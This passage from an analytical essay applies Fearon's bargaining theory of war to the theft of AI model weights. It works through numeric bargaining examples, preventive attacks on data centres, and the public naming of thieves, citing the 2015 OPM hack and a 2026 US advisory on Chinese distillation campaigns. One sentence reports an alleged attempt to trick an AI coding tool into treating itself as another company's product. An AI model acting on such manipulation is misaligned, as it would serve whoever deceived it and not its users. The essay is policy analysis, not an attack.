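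A should usually give up less than 0.05, because the thief keeps its evidence and may reveal the theft anyway. If A expects certain exposure if it refuses and a 50% chance of exposure if it agrees, it should give up at most 0.025. A can also announce the theft itself. If A would lose only 0.02 by doing so, because people are kinder to a government that confesses, the thief can't get more than 0.02. This limit rises the longer A waits, because a late confession is nearly as embarrassing as exposure. If disclosure would bring A the allied sanctions worth 0.08, A is better off disclosing, and the threat gives the thief no leverage.

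A rival that discovers a hidden accident is in a stronger position. A would have hoped for 0.77, but a rival that knows how weak A is can refuse to let it have more than 0.65, a gain of 0.12 for the rival. The rival can then ask for another 0.05 to keep the accident secret from others, assuming exposure would do A the same harm. A might end up with 0.60.

### What victim and thief may not know

The example so far assumes that the thief knows exactly how much the theft changed p, which is unlikely. The copy may have a flaw that the thief hasn't found, or A may have trained a better AI model that it hasn't released. Suppose B thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the copy is useless, which would leave p at 0.70. B's estimate of p is then 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.58, and B will accept a deal that gives A up to 0.68. If the copy works perfectly, B's doubt is worth 0.03 to A.

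A could lose this small advantage by disclosing the theft. If ministers looked alarmed and the developer's investors fled, B would conclude that it had stolen something valuable. A could pretend not to care, but B would expect a worried victim to do that too. In this case silence does affect B, because it hides how valuable the copy is, though not that B has it.

A's unreleased successor raises the same kind of problem. Suppose it would bring p back to 0.70, but B sees only a 0.2 probability that A has such a model. A will get 0.68 in the talks, although its real strength would justify 0.80. A would like to show B the successor, but a convincing demonstration could help B copy or steal it too.

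Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance of winning at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not convince the Russians of this just by telling them, because they had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plan would have made winning harder. A state with a strong secret AI model may likewise have power that it can't use in negotiations without losing some of it.

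A may also be unsure whether B has the chips and engineers to make good use of the copy. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B has got the copy working. If A demands 0.65, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.80, B will accept when the copy doesn't work and refuse when it does, so A can expect 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.695. This is more than 0.65, so A will make the larger demand, although it carries a 30% risk of a contest that neither side wants. A gains from taking this risk as long as it puts the chance of a working copy below about 43%.

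B could tell A that the copy works, but B would gain 0.15 by saying so even if the copy were useless. A convincing demonstration would mean confessing to the theft. So if B tries to benefit from the theft in the talks while keeping it secret, A may not believe in B's new strength until they are already in a contest.

### How much of a lead a theft removes

The fall from 0.70 to 0.55 is invented, and experts disagree about how large the real effect would be. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks). They write that stolen weights could let a rival close the gap quickly and cheaply, cancelling some of the leader's advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes a little further, arguing that a huge lead is unlikely because rivals may always be able to catch up through theft, provided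 they have the skill to use and improve what they steal.

A state whose AI model is stolen probably doesn't lose its whole advantage, because it still has its chips, power stations, engineers and army. Companies can lose more. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting model weights while they are running on rented or shared machines, makes the strongest claim, that a thief can eliminate many developers' competitive advantage entirely because the trained model is their whole product. A company that sells access to a model, for example, may lose its customers to a cheaper copy.

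If AI leadership mainly depends on computing power, a thief with few chips might lower p only to 0.65, and A could still get 0.75. The effect on military strength could be smaller still. *Against racing to AGI* mentions the view that armies depend mostly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a better AI model can't produce by itself. Both sides can usually estimate how many chips the other has, so the thief's chip supply affects how much A loses but gives A little reason to hide the loss.

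The rival may also have caught up by other means before the theft. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, reported that distillation had significantly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs. If distillation had already lowered p to 0.65, stealing the weights would lower it by at most another 0.10 in this example.

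The effect of a theft may grow over time if the stolen AI model can help with AI research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a foreign power obtains the weights of an advanced model called Agent-2, and then a sprint begins to copy and enlarge it. The scenario illustrates why p may be different by the next round of talks, though it isn't evidence that such a sprint would happen.

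### Changing power and the danger of bluffing

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states can't always trust each other to keep an agreement. A state that is about to grow stronger may promise not to demand better terms later, but it can break that promise once it is stronger. Its rival may prefer to fight before that happens.

A theft can create this problem if the thief needs time to put its copy to use. Suppose the two states renegotiate every year for ten years over a prize worth 1 each year, and whoever wins a contest keeps the prize for the remaining years. In the first year p is still 0.70, but it then falls to 0.55 because the copy is working.

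- If A starts a contest now, it can expect 10 × 0.70 − 0.10 = 6.90.
- If A waits, B could secure 9 × 0.45 − 0.10 = 3.95 from the last nine years by fighting, so A can get at most 5.05 from them.
- Even if B let A have the whole prize in the first year, A would end up with only 6.05.

A would therefore do better to fight at once. This depends on fighting reducing each side's payoff by only 0.10, which is small compared with ten years of prizes. If it reduced each payoff by 1, A would get 6.00 by fighting immediately and could get up to 6.95 by waiting, so the two sides could settle.

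B could solve the problem by giving up its new strength, as states in earlier centuries sometimes handed over territory to reassure a neighbour. But A can't check that B has deleted every copy of the stolen model as easily as it could check that troops had left a province. To prove the deletion, B would have to open its most secret computers to inspection. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on arms control research, note that governments often reject agreements because proving compliance would expose too much. B also has a strong reason to hide the theft during this first year, since A has no reason to act early if it hasn't noticed the theft.

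After an accident, revealing the damage can be more dangerous than hiding it. Suppose the accident lowers A's chance of winning a contest to 0.55 this year, but the chance will return to 0.70 once A has repaired the damage. If B knew this, it could expect 10 × 0.45 − 0.10 = 4.40 from a contest now, compared with at most 3.80 from waiting, even if A gave it the whole prize in the first year. By hiding its temporary weakness, A may get better terms and also avoid a contest.

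Looking strong can also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states will do whatever they must to survive. On these assumptions, a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the leader's AI models may attack the leader's data centres before the leader builds superintelligence. A theft could therefore make an attack on the victim less likely, even as it weakens the victim's position in talks. A state that hides a serious accident might frighten its rival into attacking a project that had already failed.

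Katzke and Futerman doubt that a government could mislead a rival about how close it was to superintelligence, because the rival could watch construction, energy use, supply chains and researchers. A single accident inside a visible building is easier to hide. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a state that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes the centre is training its rival's most advanced system. The state might make that mistake because the rival had begun hiding its work.

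Patell and Guest consider less extreme conditions, in which a rival may doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, that the leading state is about to get it, or that the leading state would use it to threaten other countries' survival. The rival might also expect to catch up later. Each of these beliefs makes a preventive attack less attractive, so a government that exaggerates its AI capabilities to get a better deal increases the fear that could lead to an attack. Bluffing is probably safest in an ordinary dispute over trade or chips, where neither side thinks its survival is at stake.

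### Limits of the model

Fearon's basic model has two players, each acting as a single person. But the thief's diplomats may not know about the stolen weights, and would then refuse or accept demands as if there had been no theft. Each government may also be trying to influence others besides its opponent. Before the Iraq War of 2003, Saddam Hussein had to consider Iran and Iraq's Kurds as well as the United States, and might have wanted to look stronger to them than was wise in his dispute with Washington. Similarly, a victim of theft may accept a poor deal to hide the theft from its allies, or reject a good one so that other rivals don't conclude they would gain by stealing from it.

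The final demand is another simplification, because it gives A everything the two sides save by avoiding a contest. In most negotiations they would share those savings. If they split the bargaining range evenly, A would get 0.70 before the theft and 0.55 after it, so it would still lose 0.15. It would also still gain nothing by hiding the theft from a thief that knew its effect.

Even with good estimates of p and the costs, nobody could use the model to predict a particular conflict. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The calculations can show which way a secret shifts the terms, but the outcome of a real negotiation may still depend on a misunderstanding or a minister's temper.

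It is also unclear whether anyone could estimate p. There has never been a contest between states with AI of this kind, so analysts with the same evidence could reach very different conclusions about how much a stolen model matters. Fearon sets such disagreements aside because fully rational states with the same information should agree, but governments are not fully rational. If A's analysts put p at 0.70 after the theft and B's put it at 0.40, A will accept no less than 0.60 and B will offer no more than 0.50, so the talks will fail even if neither side has kept secrets from the other.

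## Naming the thief in public as a means of pressure

A public accusation tells the thief almost nothing new about the theft, so any pressure it creates comes from changing what other people know or what the accuser is likely to do next.

### Uses of an accusation

Naming the thief in public can help the victim recruit allies. A victim can brief a friendly government in private, but that government may need public grounds before its parliament and companies will accept the cost of joining sanctions. TechRadar reports that in spring 2026 the US State Department asked its diplomats around the world to raise the distillation of American models with foreign governments. A campaign that large would be hard to run on confidential briefings alone.

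Sanctions usually require an accusation, because officials who freeze a company's assets have to name the company and give a reason. *US Preparing Sanctions Over Alleged Chinese Cybertheft* (Beattie, 2015) mentions an executive order in which President Obama declared malicious hacking a national emergency so that the government could freeze the assets of those responsible.

An accusation can also commit the accuser to act, because a leader who names a thief and then does nothing may lose political support at home. It can also warn other targets, who can look for the same intruders in their own systems. The warning is useful even if the thief doesn't care about its reputation.

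Some kinds of pressure work better without publicity. *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (Poznansky, 2021) quotes Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, on how to answer Russia's hacking of the software firm SolarWinds. Sullivan thought the most effective measures would probably be ones the Russians understood but the rest of the world might not see.

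How much exposure hurts a state depends on why it was hiding. According to Poznansky, governments hide sabotage and election meddling for political reasons, such as deceiving their own citizens or concealing a breach of international law, so the victim may gain by exposing them. Spies hide mainly to keep their access. A thief that has finished copying a model's weights needs further access only to steal the next version, so exposure threatens it less than it would have before it finished. Poznansky adds that states have difficulty punishing others for spying that their own agencies intend to continue.

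### When accusing pays

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models the victim's choice as a mathematical game. The attacker decides whether to attack. If it does, it gains *G* and the victim loses *L*. The victim then decides whether to blame the attacker.

The effect of public blame depends on whether the attacker is "vulnerable", meaning that blame can hurt it. It might be open to a counterattack, or in a diplomatic position where a scandal would be damaging. Blaming a vulnerable attacker causes it a loss *l* and gives the victim a gain *g*. If the attacker isn't vulnerable, blaming it only makes the victim look powerless or brings retaliation. Staying silent can also hurt the victim, mostly through public anger at a government that does nothing.

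A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable should always blame it. If it knows the attacker is not vulnerable, it should do so only when staying silent would hurt it more than a futile accusation would. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building, and why Japan did not directly accuse China of halting rare-earth exports to get a detained fishing captain released. Both countries knew they had no good way to retaliate.

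The victim often can't tell whether the attacker is vulnerable. Let *v* be the probability it assigns to the attacker being vulnerable, *g* its gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, *C* its loss from blaming one that isn't, and *n* its loss from staying silent. The expected value of blame is then *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C*, and the expected value of silence is −*n*, so blame is better when *v* is greater than (*C* − *n*) ÷ (*g* + *C*).

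Suppose *g* is 2 and *C* is 4. If nobody at home knows about the theft, silence does the victim no harm, and it should accuse only if it is at least 67% sure that the thief is vulnerable. If newspapers have the story and the harm from silence would be 3, then 17% is enough. A leak can therefore push a government into an accusation it doesn't expect to work. Edwards and colleagues cite 2016, when public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would have much effect.

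The size of the loss, *L*, does not appear in the formula, because the victim has lost it whether or not it goes public. Losing an extremely valuable AI model is therefore not in itself a reason to accuse anyone, though the public would be angrier if it found out. In the formal model, the victim also has a rather cynical reason to hide a theft. When it can't hurt the attacker, one of the few things it can still do is keep public outcry low.

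Blame is a weak deterrent in this game. A vulnerable attacker that expects blame will still attack if its gain, *G*, is greater than the penalty, *l*. If the victim would blame the attacker only after learning for certain that it is vulnerable, the attacker holds back when it puts the chance of that above *G* ÷ *l*, which is 62.5% for a gain of 5 and a penalty of 8. Better detective work by the victim can raise the chance, but it won't deter an attacker whose gain exceeds the penalty. A frontier model might well be worth more than any embarrassment, so the victim would have to add sanctions or another penalty that the thief cares about.

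The advice to always blame a vulnerable attacker is the hardest part to apply to stolen weights. Edwards and colleagues assume that assigning blame harms the victim only when the attacker isn't vulnerable. In the theft imagined earlier, the victim could lose its source in the thief's laboratory even if the accusation hurt the thief badly. The game also leaves out a private confrontation, which might achieve some of the benefit with less harm to the victim.

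### The American personnel records

In June 2015 the US government announced that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. By July it had said that they stole the background-check records of 21.5 million people. Most had applied for a government job or security clearance, and others were their spouses or partners. The files included details such as debts, drug use and foreign contacts, which are useful to anyone hoping to recruit or blackmail an official.

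James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect that June and added that one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for what they had done. The administration made no formal accusation. The Washington Post reported in July that this was partly because officials worried about revealing what American spies could do. Clapper's remark suggests that they also held back because the United States would have taken the same kind of files from China if it could.

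Washington treated the theft of company secrets differently. In May 2014 it had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American firms. At the end of August 2015, a month before President Xi Jinping's first state visit, newspapers reported that Washington was preparing sanctions as well. *U.S. Developing Sanctions against China over Cyberthefts* (The Stream, reprinting the Washington Post) reported that, according to officials, Chinese hackers had taken nuclear plant designs, search engine source code and energy companies' negotiating positions. *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) reported that officials expected to target about five companies. The sanctions were for commercial theft, so they would not have punished anyone for taking the personnel records.

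Susan Rice, the national security adviser, was in China at the time to settle what the visit would produce (Pacific Forum, 2015). Senior officials from both countries then met in mid-September. On 16 September Obama told business leaders that the United States was preparing measures to show it was more than "mildly upset" (Davis, 2015, *Obama Hints at Sanctions Against China Over Cyberattacks*). The same day, *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (Hackett, 2015) reported that the sanctions now seemed unlikely.

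Lawfare's *Disconcerting U.S. Cyber Deterrence Troubles Continue* had already complained that the administration had threatened such sanctions for years and that "little if anything ever happens." If Beijing also doubted that sanctions would follow, the threat put little pressure on it.

On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber-theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The Obama administration never imposed the threatened sanctions. Brookings, a Washington think tank, had urged such a pledge before the visit but noted that a pledge would not necessarily prevent sanctions, so the threat of them could still have mattered after the announcement.

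Former American officials have credited the threat of sanctions with producing the agreement. They are judging their own policy, but their claim is plausible because the threat was specific and sanctions would have spoiled a visit that Xi wanted to go well. The accusation alone is less likely to have worked, because Washington had been complaining about Chinese hacking for years and the Chinese government already knew what its hackers were doing.

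The pledge did not cover the personnel records, because the hackers had taken them for intelligence purposes. That December, China's state news agency said the theft had turned out to be an ordinary crime. Washington did not publicly endorse this claim, but because it had made no formal accusation, it did not have to contradict the claim either.

### The fall in intrusions

In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by the 72 China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. This is the best-known measurement, and it roughly matches what American officials were saying. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain how it started.

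The indictments of May 2014 fit the timing better, and the Washington Post reported in late 2015 that the Chinese military had cut back its commercial hacking after them. Xi was also fighting corruption and reorganising the armed forces, which probably left officers less freedom to steal for private clients. Edwards and colleagues suggest that China may have been in a diplomatic position where exposure would hurt it. FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, so its count may also have fallen because the hackers became harder to detect. More than one of these explanations may be true, and nobody has separated their effects convincingly.

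The improvement did not last. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies, and joined Britain in saying that China had broken its promise. In early 2021 it emerged that Chinese hackers had attacked Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, in a way Poznansky calls indiscriminate. The United States and many allies jointly criticised China that July but announced no sanctions over the attack.

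A similar pledge would be less useful against model theft. Most of the benefit in 2015–16 came from fewer break-ins, but a thief needs only one successful break-in to get a model's weights. If a state laboratory used a stolen model for weapons research or spying, the thief could also argue that the pledge's wording did not apply because it had not acted to help its companies compete.

### The distillation advisory of September 2026

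The American government spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of distillation, which copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns in April, a month before President Trump was due in Beijing. In June, Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

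The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation in their joint advisory of 8 September, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies had got around bans on Chinese users by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations" and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also said MiniMax had tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

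The agencies said the companies had done this "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory presents this awareness as an inference and gives no direct evidence of state direction. By accusing companies, Washington also made it easier for the Chinese government to stay out of the argument.

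China's foreign ministry responded the next day by telling the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that the commerce ministry also responded. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

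The charge of a double standard has some merit. CyberScoop points out that authors, artists and publishers are suing American developers for allegedly training on their work without permission. But the charge doesn't rebut the complaint about disguised accounts and broken terms of use. The Global Times also objected that the advisory gave no evidence. The agencies had listed which models each company allegedly copied and for what purpose, but outsiders can't check these claims without the underlying records.

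Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The summit produced the incident channel described earlier and extended the trade truce by two months. ABC News reported no major breakthroughs, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved. Neither ABC News nor Berkowitz mentions distillation among the outcomes.

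There is no public evidence that the advisory helped or hindered the agreement on the channel. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because Trump and Xi had several meetings planned for 2026, and almost any accusation that year would have come shortly before one. The advisory evidently didn't prevent an agreement. It may have been unrelated to the summit, since its stated purpose was to help companies detect and resist distillation.

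### Why distillation is easier to publicise

In February OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to distil their models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described one attack of 100,000 queries. Because several companies were victims, none looked uniquely careless, and no single company could have kept the matter secret. The government could also describe the campaigns without exposing a spy, by using customer records that showed, for example, accounts with similar payment details.

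Admitting to distillation is also less embarrassing for a developer than admitting to a break-in. The distillers used a service the developer was selling and did not take the model's weights. The developer's mistake was to serve customers it meant to exclude.

Publicity can also help the defenders, because the distillers spread their requests over many providers and no single company sees a whole campaign. The advisory asked companies to compare notes, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the White House had already planned to share what it knew with American developers. But publishing the advice also lets the distillers read it. The agencies recommended quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers, and SecureWorld observes that honest heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too.

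On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent boasted that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", Chan reports. The advisory gave a less optimistic assessment. In a summary credited to the NSA, Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* says that distillation lets Chinese models continually close the gap.

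### What an accusation over stolen weights would reveal

A government that accused a rival of stealing weights would have more trouble protecting its sources. In the imagined theft, the developer's logs record six weeks of copying, but only the source in the thief's laboratory can confirm that the laboratory is running the copy. If the victim publishes only the logs, experts may doubt the accusation. Edwards and colleagues recall that many doubted North Korea's responsibility for the 2014 attack on Sony until the FBI provided more evidence. If the victim sounds more certain than the logs justify, the thief will ask where the certainty comes from. The victim could say "likely", as the agencies did in September, or wait until it has evidence it can show without exposing the source, but waiting would give the thief longer to use the model.

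The victim would also have to decide how much to reveal about its security. Explaining how the intruders got in would help convince sceptics and help other developers fix the same weakness, but it would also show the next thief how to break into any developer that was slow to fix it. Warning the other developers confidentially would avoid most of this danger, and there are few enough of them to make that practical.

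Bessent's boast would not work after a theft of weights, because the thief would have the model itself and not a distilled imitation, which officials can say will always trail behind. Unless the accuser had a better model in reserve, it would be announcing that it had lost its lead. Allies might then wonder how much its help was still worth, and investors would question the developer's worth.

An accusation of theft would be stronger than one of distillation in one respect. China's commerce ministry could defend distillation as normal industry practice, but no government could say that about breaking into a company's servers and copying its most valuable files. The accused government would have to deny the theft and demand proof, and the victim would again have to decide how much of its evidence it could risk showing.
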